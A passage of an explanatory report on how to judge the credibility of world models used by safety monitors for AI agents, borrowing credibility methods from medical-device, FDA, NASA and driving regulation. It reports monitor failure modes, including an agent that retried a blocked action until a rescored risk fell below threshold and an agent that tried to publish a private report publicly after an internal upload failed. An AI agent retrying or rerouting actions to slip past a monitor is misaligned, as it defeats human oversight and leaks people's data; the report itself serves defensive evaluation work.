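# Establishing the credibility of world models that AI safety monitors depend on

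## Safety monitors that rely on a model of the world

A safety monitor checks what an AI system does or proposes to do and returns a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", that can allow, flag or block the action. Monitors for chatbots search text for abuse or dangerous instructions. Developers have since connected the same language models to tools, creating agents that run commands, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf. *DreamGuard* (2026), a paper on one monitor for agents, describes the change as a shift from content moderation to action safety. The equivalent in robotics is a safety filter, which overrides a motor command that would lead to a collision.

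Some monitors judge an action by its own features, such as a forbidden command or a suspicious address. Others use a world model, either learned or written by hand, to predict how the action will change the environment, and then judge the predicted outcome. If the prediction is wrong, the monitor can label a harmful action safe even though no part of it has malfunctioned.

### Why predict consequences

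Suppose an office agent is asked to publish a report on staff sickness. Company policy permits totals but forbids personal identifiers, and the agent proposes to publish a draft that still has a column of staff numbers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar case to explain their experiments in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*.

The same command would send out a clean report, so a filter that reads only the command finds nothing. A filter that also scans the file for strings shaped like staff numbers does better, but it would also block the draft from going to the personnel department's private folder, where it belongs. The harm depends on where the file ends up and who can read it there. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes this point about code, where the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on its destination.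 Anthropic also reports a real incident similar to the invented one. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the monitor blocked it.

The other reason to predict is that harm can be delayed. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls monitors "reactive" if they assess only the current state and the proposed action, and gives examples of harm that such monitors let through. Cleaning up log files looks harmless, but an auditor may need them later. Upgrading a computer's main copy of Python fixes an immediate error but breaks system services that depend on the old version. The paper's own monitor, also called SafePred, is one of several predictive guards for software agents. *JANUS* (2026) trains another.

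The line between reactive and predictive monitors is blurry. *OSGuard* (2026) describes its guardrail as reactive. The guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current screen and a candidate action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. But it is a language model, and may well rely on some expectation of what a click does when it labels the click "unsafe". A predictive monitor, by contrast, is designed to forecast what an action will do and to base its verdict on that forecast.

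### One check, step by step

The monitor first describes the current state. In SafePred, this description includes a text rendering of the screen, the user's task, the agent's current plan and its last few steps. For the sickness report, it should cover the draft, the folder that holds it and the site the publishing tool writes to. The monitor then takes the proposed action, "publish", as input before it is executed.

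Next, the monitor runs the world model forward. The model gives a probability for each possible next state s′ given the current state s and the action a, usually written p(s′ | s, a). Feeding each predicted state back into the model with another action produces a rollout, and the number of steps in the rollout is its horizon. Zhao and colleagues illustrate why the horizon matters with an example in which an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, publishes a version that contains prohibited identifiers, and acknowledges the result. A forecast that covers only the reading step misses the violation, which comes two actions later. But errors accumulate over long rollouts. Chen and colleagues consider them unreliable on screens that change unpredictably, so their world model writes one description of the immediate change and another of the action's longer-term effect, without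 predicting the states in between.

A world model might predict, "The report is on the public site and column F shows staff numbers." To judge whether that outcome is a problem, a monitor also needs a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. In SafePred, a language model first condenses policy documents into a list of rules. The world model then identifies the rules that the predicted outcome would break, and a fixed formula converts the list of broken rules into a risk score r.

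If r is no higher than a threshold τ, the monitor lets the action through. Otherwise it blocks the action and sends the agent the reasons. The agent then proposes something else, such as a redacted draft, which the monitor checks in turn. In some designs, the monitor only gives the agent the forecast as advice, and the agent may publish anyway.

Where the score is a probability, it has the form

r = P̂(outcome breaks the specification | estimated state, action).

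The hat on the P marks a quantity computed inside the model. A score of 0.02 means a 2% chance of trouble in the actual office only if the estimated state, the predicted change and the rules all match that office. Researchers in the guaranteed safe AI programme want to replace the score with a mathematical proof, but the proof would also be about the model.

### Forms of world model

Engineers can write the model by hand. For example, a simulator of a braking car computes the stopping distance from speed and friction. For the office agent, a hand-written model might be a table of who can open the files in each folder. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a physics simulator may come with stated assumptions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. The folder table is valid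 under a simple assumption, that nobody has changed the folder settings since the table was written.

Some monitors combine hand-written and learned parts. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes ProbGuard, whose designers wrote down conditions such as "fork in microwave" and "microwave on". ProbGuard reduces each situation to the conditions that hold in it, learns from recorded runs how often one such state follows another, and computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps. Its strength comes from the hand-written conditions. No such conditions existed for general software agents, and a rerun that used only activity names instead had too few visits to each state for reliable estimates.

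Robots that work from cameras often use learned latent dynamics. An encoder network compresses the images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the motor command. Predicting in this compressed space takes little computation, which helps when a robot must compare many possible movements. However, the compression can discard information the robot needs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the extreme case, an encoder that outputs the same constant for every scene. The second network then predicts the next latent state perfectly, even though it has no information about the scene.

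Video generators predict the images themselves, so a person can inspect a forecast by watching it. But Wang and colleagues warn that realistic images can conceal causal and physical errors. More importantly for monitors, Zhu points out that a generator trained on passive footage averages over whatever the people in the footage happened to do. Unless its developers also condition it on actions, it cannot distinguish the consequences of the proposed action from those of doing something else.

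For software agents, the usual world model is a language model that predicts in words what will happen next. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such predictions exactly matched the true next state. In SciWorld, a rule-governed text environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions matched 57% of the time without examples and 73% with three examples. A far smaller model, fine-tuned on recorded transitions, reached 98.6%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with much more varied responses, the same fine-tuned model reached 79%. The absolute figures have surely changed since these 2025 models, but an office is more like WebShop than SciWorld.

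A language-model monitor may make no separate forecast. It was trained to predict text, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that this objective has no explicit notion of action. Whatever the model has learned about causes and effects is implicit in its weights. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that is instructed to evaluate an action's real-world impact rather than the surface text of the command. The classifier's first stage outputs a single token, block or allow. That output must rest on some sense of what commands do, but it contains no prediction that anyone could later compare with what happened.

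Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether the implicit model can be read out of a network, using chess because the true rules are available for comparison. They trained 24 small networks on lists of moves, and none was sound, meaning that none kept to legal moves in every position. One network, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the legal moves the network rated likeliest. Against an opponent that chose moves to provoke errors, the figure was 97%. They also used probes, small classifiers that decode the board position from a network's internal activations. In most of the networks, the decoded position had no causal role in the next move. The networks are tiny compared with a working monitor, so the percentages do not transfer. But in a monitor too, a decodable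 picture of the world inside the network is weak evidence that its predictions depend on that picture.

### Four sources of a wrong verdict

Wang and colleagues separate errors of state, dynamics, specification, planning and execution, so that the predictive model is not blamed for a collision caused by a badly written cost function. A slightly different division, into four categories, is useful for a monitor that passes or blocks other systems' actions.

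The monitor can be wrong about the present state, perhaps because it received only the first two pages of the sickness report and the staff numbers are on page nine. Zhao and colleagues recorded a run in which an agent handling a complaint had no tool for opening the draft text. Designers sometimes withhold information on purpose. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose, which might sway its decision, or the tool outputs, where an attacker might plant instructions. As a result, when an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

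A world model can represent the current state correctly and still get the dynamics wrong. Suppose the model predicts that the publishing tool drops hidden columns when it converts a report to a web page, but the tool keeps them. The monitor will wrongly forecast a page without the hidden columns, even though it has complete information about the draft.

Even if a monitor forecasts an action's outcome perfectly, it can approve a harmful action when its specification is wrong. If the rules list only names and staff numbers as private, the monitor will pass a table that gives job title, office and month of absence, from which colleagues can identify half the people in it. The agent that could not open its draft complaint raised this problem in the same run when it said that details in the complaint would let people trace supposedly anonymous signatures on a petition.

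Finally, a correct prediction can fail to prevent the unsafe action. Zhao and colleagues describe a household simulation in which an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The monitor blocked the first attempt and recommended switching the strip off. The simulation offered no way to do that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model's second assessment still included the live strip but described the hazard as manageable and put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the benchmark's safety check. In an advisory design, an agent could similarly receive the warning about staff numbers and publish anyway.

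Real errors do not always fit into one category. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, for example that a command would overwrite shared code history, but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier amounted to consent. That mistake can involve both the present state, which includes what the user agreed to, and the specification, which defines what counts as agreement. Separating the categories is still useful because they need different repairs. For example, more training data for the world model will not supply a missing privacy rule.

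All four are honest errors. Deception by a monitor is a separate problem. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) addresses it with a safety case for a predictor meant to serve, among other things, as a guardrail on AI agents. The safety case concerns hidden goals, and LawZero states that it does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes.

### Terms for the evidence

A model can forecast well without giving people grounds to rely on it. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, contrasts prediction, which estimates what is likely, with assurance, which seeks justified confidence that a system stays acceptably safe as conditions change. Assurance terms predate today's world models and have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

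| Term | Meaning | In the case of the sickness report |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | The stated decision, conditions and role for which someone relies on a model | Deciding whether a text report may go on the public site without a human reader |
| Verification | Checking that the implementation and solution of a model match its designers' intentions | A tester confirms that a score of 0.71 blocks when the threshold is 0.7 |
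| Validation | Checking a model's predictions against real observations for a stated use | Staff publish 200 dummy reports to a copy of the site and compare each page with the forecast |
| Credibility | The trust in a model's predictions that the evidence justifies for a stated context of use | The 200 trials justify some reliance for text reports and almost none for spreadsheets |
| Domain of applicability | The range of conditions and actions for which there is reason to rely on the predictions | Text documents that go through the company's own publishing tool |
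| Aleatoric uncertainty | Uncertainty from randomness in the environment itself, which more data does not remove | Whether a stranger opens the page before someone takes it down |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce | Whether the tool keeps hidden columns, which nobody has tried |
| Missed harm | A harmful action that the monitor passes as safe | The report goes out with the staff numbers in it |
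| False alarm | A harmless action that the monitor flags or blocks | The monitor stops a clean report because its invoice numbers resemble staff numbers |

Several of these terms have no meaning until someone specifies what the model is for. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* therefore ties validation to a model's intended use rather than its type. The use also determines which errors matter. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a safety-relevant relation, such as which action gets selected or whether a plan is feasible. For the privacy check, a forecast that gets the web page's columns right is good enough even if it gets the font wrong.

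Epistemic uncertainty is the more dangerous of the two kinds because a model's own probabilities may not reflect it. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car turning left across traffic while a parked vehicle hides a pedestrian. If the model of the junction cannot represent hidden pedestrians, adjusting its probabilities will not make it account for this one. A monitor whose model cannot represent hidden columns has the same problem, and it may report a very low risk.

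A monitor that misses fewer dangerous actions usually raises more false alarms. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff. The fast first stage missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage that re-examines flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

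Someone relying on a single "safe" verdict needs to know the chance that the action is harmful even though the monitor passed it. That chance depends on how common dangerous actions are, as well as on the monitor's error rates. If the two-stage rates held in an office where one proposed action in 1,000 is dangerous, about one passed action in 5,900 would be harmful. If one in ten were dangerous, about one passed action in 54 would be harmful. The error rates also come from particular test cases, and the monitor may do better or worse on the next action the agent proposes. Anyone using such a monitor therefore has to judge how much to trust a "safe" verdict, given the evidence about the monitor's world model.

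## How engineers judge whether a simulation is fit for its use

Makers of medical implants also have to judge whether their simulations are good enough to use. A company can test a new bone plate by bending many plates in a laboratory, or by bending a few and simulating the rest. If it uses simulation, someone has to decide how far the simulated results can replace physical tests. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a standard for making that decision, called V&V 40 after "verification and validation". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed the same approach in its November 2023 guidance for device makers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*.

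Both documents help engineers judge how much testing a particular use of a model calls for. Engineers already had manuals for running tests. ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, written by the committee drafting the standard, explains that they lacked a way to decide how much testing was enough. That depends on the harm that could follow if people relied on the model and it was wrong, so the procedure starts with the decision the model will inform and turns to the software later.

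### From a question to a judgement

The manufacturer first writes down the question the model will help to answer. In an FDA webinar on the guidance, Pathmanathan (2024) told manufacturers to ask about the real world rather than the model, and to avoid questions as broad as "Is the device safe?" A usable question is whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loads.

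The next step is to define the context of use, which states what the model will compute, how people will use the output, and what other evidence they will have. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft about drugs that borrows these early steps from V&V 40, gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in past trials every participant stayed under hospital observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company proposes to send low-risk participants home, using only an AI model's output to identify them. Drug B comes in vials. An AI system checks the fill level of every vial from images, but staff also measure the volume in a sample from each batch before release.

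The company uses the context of use to assess the model risk, which is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk combines the model's influence, which is its weight relative to the other evidence, with the consequence of a wrong decision. For Drug A, the FDA rates both high, so the model risk is high. For Drug B, the consequence is also high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors, but the sample measurements reduce the model's influence to low and the model risk to medium.

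The accuracy of the two AI systems does not affect these ratings. FDA also wants companies to rate the consequence without considering how they will use a model. This prevents a circular argument in which a company calls the stakes low because its model is good, then does little testing because the stakes are low.

The model risk determines the credibility goals. V&V 40 divides credibility into factors, and for each factor the company lists possible activities from weakest to strongest and picks a target. One example on ASME's slides is comparing computed with measured results. At the weakest level, an engineer looks at the two side by side. At a stronger level, the engineer calculates the difference between each pair of results, and at the strongest levels also accounts for uncertainty in the measurement, the computation or both. Pathmanathan's example is the number of physical samples,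 which ranges from one to several to enough for statistics.

*In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) divides the factors into verification, validation and applicability. Engineers verify the code by running it on problems with known exact answers. They verify a particular calculation by estimating its numerical error, for instance by dividing the simulated object into smaller and smaller pieces and checking whether the answer settles. Viceconti and colleagues state that validation is impossible without measurements from outside the model. Applicability concerns how far the test differs from the intended use. A model of how bone changes around a hip implant may have matched strain gauges on a synthetic bone in a laboratory, while its users care about living bone in patients. The company then needs to argue that the laboratory result is relevant to patients.

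Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied the procedure to one simulation of a titanium plate for broken ribs, used in two roles. In the stand-alone role, a manufacturer adds screw holes to the plate and relies on the simulation alone to show that the change does not weaken it. In the supporting role, the manufacturer introduces pre-bent shapes and uses the simulation alongside tests of real ones. A failed plate can mean another operation, which Park and Lee rated a medium consequence in both roles, so the roles differed only in how much influence the simulation had. They set targets for 23 factors, and the simulation agreed with laboratory bending tests to within 5%.

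Park and Lee used one set of tests for both of the simulation's roles. They ran the tests needed for the more demanding role, which also covered the less demanding one, and varied only the required agreement, which was 10% for the supporting role. Even these tests had weaknesses. They used a single loading condition, the lowest level on the scale for that factor. For the plates with extra holes, the simulation predicted a change of under 0.2%, but Park and Lee did not bend one of those plates to check, although they say a physical test would add useful evidence.

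Park and Lee's statistical criterion is |E| / U_val < 1, where E is the difference between simulation and experiment and U_val is the combined uncertainty of the comparison. Even a large error passes if the experiment is noisy enough, so a criterion of this kind is safe only alongside a limit on the error itself, which they also set.

According to Pathmanathan, V&V 40 implicitly assumes controlled bench tests like these. The FDA guidance accepts more kinds of evidence, in eight categories that include results from living subjects, comparisons with population data, calibration records and arguments that the model's assumptions are plausible. The wider range matters for monitors because there is no equivalent of a bending rig for testing a model of an office.

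The company judges adequacy twice. Before testing, it explains why the planned evidence would be enough if the results came out as expected, which makes it harder to choose a pass mark after seeing the scores. Once the results are in, it decides again, using engineering and clinical judgement. Pathmanathan's list of things to consider at this second stage includes how close the predictions are to a safety threshold. A 10% error hardly matters when the predicted stress is a third of what would break the plate, but it matters a great deal when the predicted stress is 95% of that limit.

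A model that fails its assessment can sometimes still be used. The FDA's draft guidance on drugs lets the company reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test more rigorously or add training data, add controls to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or narrow the model's use. The ASME committee had already told engineers to redefine the context of use if they could not carry out the plan.

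*Trustworthiness in Simulation*, from the simulation software company ESRD, objects to the whole approach. It argues that the ASME and NASA standards check whether somebody performed suitable activities, while a decision-maker needs to know how large the error is in the quantity that matters. The criticism is partly fair, because a company could document 23 factors thoroughly and still have no error figure for the decision in hand. But agreement with measurements is one of the factors, and the procedure allows a company to state its goal as a maximum error, as Park and Lee did, although the standard does not supply the number.

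### Acceptance as a separate act

The US military has long treated authorising the use of a model as a separate step from gathering evidence about it. Under Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, which sets out the military's practice of verification, validation and accreditation, accreditation is the official decision that a model and its data are acceptable for a specific purpose. Developers and testers supply the evidence, and an accreditation authority, who acts for the organisation that will use the results, makes the decision. If the air force accredits a flight simulator for training pilots, an engineer who wants to use it to predict the stresses on a wing needs a new decision, even if much of the old evidence helps.

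NASA developed its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in response to the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Before the loss, engineers had applied a damage model far outside the cases used to calibrate it. Under the standard, analysts score a model from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors. Some of these are easy to forget once a model has passed its tests, such as where the inputs for the current run came from and how the model has performed in earlier uses. Analysts must also report a result's uncertainty to the decision-maker and warn explicitly if they violated the model's assumptions or ran it outside its limits.

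According to *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology*, NASA's scale and V&V 40 have much in common. Both start with the use and the risk, and both set goals before anyone assesses the model. But NASA prescribes the level required for each activity at each level of risk, whereas the V&V 40 committee left that responsibility with the individual organisation, according to *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work*, an article by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS. The V&V 40 approach has a weakness for monitors, because the company that chooses the required level often also wants to deploy the agent.

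Drug manufacturing also treats fitness for use as a separate decision. CMAC's *Stage 7*, part of a guide from a British research centre for medicines manufacturing, includes a formal point at which people decide whether a model is fit for its context of use and send it back for more work if it is not. For learned world models, Stanford Law School asks who approved the evidence and who can stop deployment if the evidence proves inadequate. In many software teams, a monitor would go live when someone merged a change, without anyone formally approving the evidence.

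### A credibility plan for the office monitor

The procedure applies to the monitor that checks the office agent's sickness report, though parts of the procedure need adapting. A suitable question of interest is "Would publishing this report let an outsider identify an employee who was off sick?" because it concerns the report and its readers. "Is the monitor accurate?" would be unsuitable because it concerns the model, and "Is the agent safe?" would be too broad.

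Suppose the company is considering two uses. In the advisory use, a member of the personnel department sees the monitor's verdict, opens the draft and decides. In the unsupervised use, a "safe" verdict publishes the report immediately, and strangers may copy the page before anybody notices a mistake. The consequence of a wrong decision is high in both uses because the same private facts get out. The world model's influence is medium when a careful reader also checks the draft, but high when nobody does, which puts the monitor in the same position as the model for Drug A.

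The table gives one possible plan. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Verdict advises a person | Verdict alone permits publication |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
| Influence of the world model | Medium, if the person reads the draft | High |
| Harmful test drafts, with no misses | About 60 | About 300 |
| Comparison with reality | Testers check whether each verdict was right | Testers also compare each forecast with the page that appears on a copy of the site |
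| Verification | Tests of the threshold and of file handling | The same, plus repeated runs of each draft and a test that a crash blocks publication |
| Privacy rules | The reader can notice a missing rule | Outsiders try to identify employees from reports that the monitor passed |
| Kinds of file that nobody has tested | The monitor warns the reader | The monitor blocks them |
| Test of the human reader | Staff review drafts with the verdicts attached | None |
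| Acceptance | Head of personnel | Data protection officer, for named versions of the model and the publishing tool |

The number of test drafts follows from a target. Say the company wants at most one harmful draft in 100 to reach the public. Without a human reader, the monitor itself may miss no more than 1%. If testers submit n independent harmful drafts and the monitor catches every one, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate for drafts of that kind is below p once

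(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For p = 0.01, that takes 299 drafts. In the advisory use, if the reader overlooks one in five of the harmful drafts that the monitor passes, the monitor can have a miss rate of 5%, because the monitor and reader together then miss only 1% (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). For that miss rate, 59 drafts are enough.

So the saving of 240 test drafts depends entirely on the reader, and the company needs evidence about the reader too. The drafts that get past the monitor will tend to be the difficult ones. A hidden column is as easy for a person to overlook as for a language model, and a "safe" label may also encourage people to skim. If readers who have seen the label overlook three in five of these drafts, 3% of harmful drafts get out, three times the target. The FDA's draft guidance on drugs recommends evaluating the human and the AI as a team when a human is in the loop. For the sickness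 report, that means giving staff a mixture of clean and harmful drafts with the monitor's real verdicts attached, and counting how many of each they publish.

Comparing forecasts with real pages takes more work than checking verdicts. It becomes worthwhile in the unsupervised use because a wrong forecast can still lead to a right verdict, and the same error may lead to a wrong verdict on the next draft. A company whose monitor outputs only "allow" or "block" cannot make this comparison, so it has to count right and wrong verdicts instead.

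Verification changes the most when these methods are applied to language models. A bone-plate simulation solves equations, so engineers can check it against a case with an exact solution, but no such case exists for a language model that forecasts the effect of a publishing command. Code verification is then limited to the software around the model, such as checking whether the monitor receives the whole draft or only the first two pages. The closest equivalent to calculation verification is running the model repeatedly on the same draft. If the model samples its output, it might score the draft 0.5 on one run and 0.8 on the next, on either side of a blocking threshold of 0.7. A person reading the scores can tolerate some variation, but an agent that may resubmit a blocked draft unchanged will eventually get a score below the threshold and publish.

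Unsupervised use also requires more evidence about the privacy rules, because no personnel officer sees the draft, and an officer may notice identifying details that no rule mentions. V&V 40 would not require anyone to test these rules, which belong to the safety specification and not to the world model.

In the unsupervised use, a false alarm delays a report, but in the advisory use, frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore the monitor even when a warning is correct. So the company needs better evidence about false alarms for the advisory use, even though the overall model risk is lower there.

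If the company cannot assemble 300 realistic harmful drafts, it has the choices that the FDA gives drug companies. It could restrict unsupervised publication to plain text and have a person review spreadsheets. It could publish each report on an internal site a day before releasing it, which leaves time to undo a mistake. Or it could add a second check, as the maker of Drug B does by measuring sample vials. A second check reduces the world model's influence only if the two checks fail in different circumstances. A script that searches the finished web page for staff numbers uses different information from a forecast made in advance, unlike a second query to the same language model.

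### How far official rules reach learned models

None of the medical documents applies to an office monitor, and the FDA's device guidance would not cover most learned world models even inside a medical device. FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* states that it applies to physics-based or mechanistic models and not to standalone machine learning. For a hybrid model, such as a physical simulation with a learned component, only the first-principles parts are in scope. Scope depends on how a model is built rather than on its role. The guidance does cover simulations that run inside a device's software and compute a patient's condition from their data, which is much the same job as the world model does in a monitor.

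*Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* comes closer to automatic action. It applies V&V 40 to simulated patients that engineers use to develop closed-loop devices for critical care, which adjust a treatment automatically based on the patient's measurements. However, the simulated patient helps engineers test the controller in advance, while a monitor's world model has to be accurate about the specific case the monitor is judging.

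FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on drugs covers AI models, including machine learning, whose output supports regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. It excludes drug discovery. Its seven-step procedure takes the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk almost unchanged from V&V 40. Instead of evidence about equations and mesh refinement, FDA wants companies to describe the training data, show that the test data are independent of them, and report performance with confidence intervals. Machine-learning developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during development, but FDA does not use the word in that sense.

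The draft had apparently not been finalized by late October 2026. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* (June 2026 version) calls it a draft, and FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, whose entries run to 20 October, lists no final version. Even a final version would contain only recommendations, which would not bind companies. Staff changes have made the timetable hard to predict. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, who is listed as a contact on the draft, said that it was unclear who now led the agency-wide efforts.

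In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten guiding principles for AI in drug development. In June the FDA issued the final text of M15, an international guideline on using models in drug development, and CMAC's *Stage 3* cites it for rating model risk by influence and consequence. Agreement on rating risk this way now extends well beyond medical devices. Companies and regulators still negotiate how much evidence a learned model needs at each level of risk.

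Regulators of automated driving have set requirements for the simulation tools themselves. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allows a manufacturer to use simulation for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or a public road. The manufacturer must demonstrate the tool's scope, its validity for the scenario concerned, and the correlation of its results with physical tests. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, is more detailed. As adopted in 2022, it requires manufacturers to document the virtual toolchain's assumptions and limits, the origin of its data, and the expertise of the people who run it. They must also assess how critical the simulation is to the safety argument, verify the code and calculations, and validate the results against physical tests using stated measures.

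Both driving rules depend on what the tool is used for, and neither exempts learned simulators, as the FDA's device guidance does. A manufacturer that tested its car in a learned traffic simulator would therefore have to show that the simulator matches physical tests. But if the car carries a monitor that forecasts traffic while the car drives, the forecasting model is part of the vehicle under approval. The authority examines that model through the vehicle's behaviour, and the toolchain provisions don't require a separate credibility file for it.

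### Truth or adequacy

All of these procedures assume that people can validate a model. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz denied this in "Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (*Science*, 1994). They were writing about models of groundwater and similar systems. Governments use these models for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste. They argued that nobody can verify or validate such a model if that means establishing that it is true.

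Their main reason is that natural systems are open. A modeller never knows all the inputs and has to fill the gaps with assumptions, for example about the rock between two boreholes. If a prediction fails, the modeller cannot tell for certain whether the theory or an assumption is to blame. A successful prediction does not prove the model true either, because a different model might have made the same prediction, or two errors in the model might have cancelled out. On this view, successful predictions do confirm a model, but only partly and by degrees, and a good match with the past does not guarantee one in the future.

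Offices are open systems too, and cancelling errors are easy to construct. Suppose a world model wrongly represents a publishing tool as keeping comments and dropping hidden columns, when the tool does the opposite. Testers prepare 200 drafts with staff numbers in both places. The monitor correctly predicts a leak every time, but its prediction is based on the comments, while the numbers actually leak through the hidden column. When somebody later submits a draft with staff numbers only in a hidden column, the monitor passes it and the numbers leak.

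Climate modellers know that their models are false in many respects, so evidence can hardly confirm that the models are true. In "Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling" (2009), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that scientists can instead confirm the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Her later article "Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View" (2020) adds that adequacy depends not only on how well the model matches its target, but also on who uses it, by what method and in what circumstances. A model that suits an expert with time to check the output may be inadequate for a novice in a hurry.

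The FDA's definition of context of use and the plan for the office monitor are both close to Parker's position. The same world model may be adequate as advice to a careful reader but inadequate as the only check. For a company choosing what to test, asking whether the model is adequate for its intended use is much more useful than asking whether it is true.

It does not solve the problem that Oreskes and colleagues raised. "Adequate for deciding which reports to publish" is a claim about reports that nobody has written yet, so 200 successes are still only partial evidence for it. Parker warns that a good fit to past climate data may be weak evidence of a model's adequacy for predicting future change. The testers could expose the false beliefs by using some drafts that have only comments and others that have only hidden columns, but they can separate features this way only if they think of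 them.

A company that took the argument of Oreskes and colleagues seriously would stop writing "validated world model" when it accepts a monitor, because the phrase suggests a finished property of the software. Following Parker's view, it would instead state that a named version is adequate for text reports, with the current publishing tool and folder settings, on the basis of particular tests. Once the tool's supplier sends an update, that statement no longer covers the monitor's work, even if every verdict still looks the same.

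## When test evidence carries over to a new case

Suppose staff published 200 dummy text reports, each 2 to 40 pages long, to a copy of the site, and every page matched the monitor's forecast. The agent now proposes to publish a 25-page report, a length the staff didn't test, and a spreadsheet with 12,000 rows. The trials are good evidence about the report but poor evidence about the spreadsheet. Applying the results to either file requires an argument that addresses applicability, a factor in V&V 40.

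Relying on the forecast for a 25-page report is interpolation, because the testers tried both shorter and longer reports. Relying on it for a 400-page report would be extrapolation. With several inputs the boundary is harder to find, because each input can be within its tested range while the combination is new. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The wind and the humidity were both high but within the region's historical record. Together they carried more moisture north than had ever been recorded there, and the rainfall was nearly twice the previous maximum. The same problem arises on a small scale with office documents. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a document has comments or hidden text, allow 1,024 combinations, so 200 test reports must leave most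 of them untried.

### What the argument has to establish

Test evidence carries over to a new case only if the same mechanism is at work in both. If the publishing tool converts text documents with one routine and spreadsheets with another, success with text documents is weak evidence about spreadsheets, even for files of the same size. Evaluators can't tell from the files alone whether the routines differ, so they have to know how the tool works or try it on spreadsheets.

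The test must also have measured the quantity that the decision depends on. Suppose a site offers the original file for download, but the testers compared only the visible text of each page with the forecast. Their test doesn't show whether the model correctly forecast what a reader can obtain. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in two world models for driving. The model with the more realistic video was worse at following its input actions, so a test of realism would have favoured the wrong model for judging actions.

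Finally, the inputs and their combinations should lie within the tested range. Where they do not, good results within the range are not by themselves a reason to extend it, but knowledge of the mechanism can sometimes provide one. For example, if the company tested the tool only up to page 40 but knows that it processes each page separately, the tool will probably treat page 400 the same way.

### Crater and the loss of Columbia

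On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers had until the shuttle's return to work out whether the damage would let in the heat of re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes their use of a program called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a heat-shield tile. Its equation descends from a 1966 formula for micrometeoroids:

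p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, ρ_P is its density, V is the part of its velocity directed into the tile, and V* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The 0.0195 is an empirical constant. Engineers had checked the equation against tests in which pieces of foam, ice and metal, none larger than 3 cubic inches, hit single tiles. They tried nothing larger because they did not believe larger debris could hit the shuttle.

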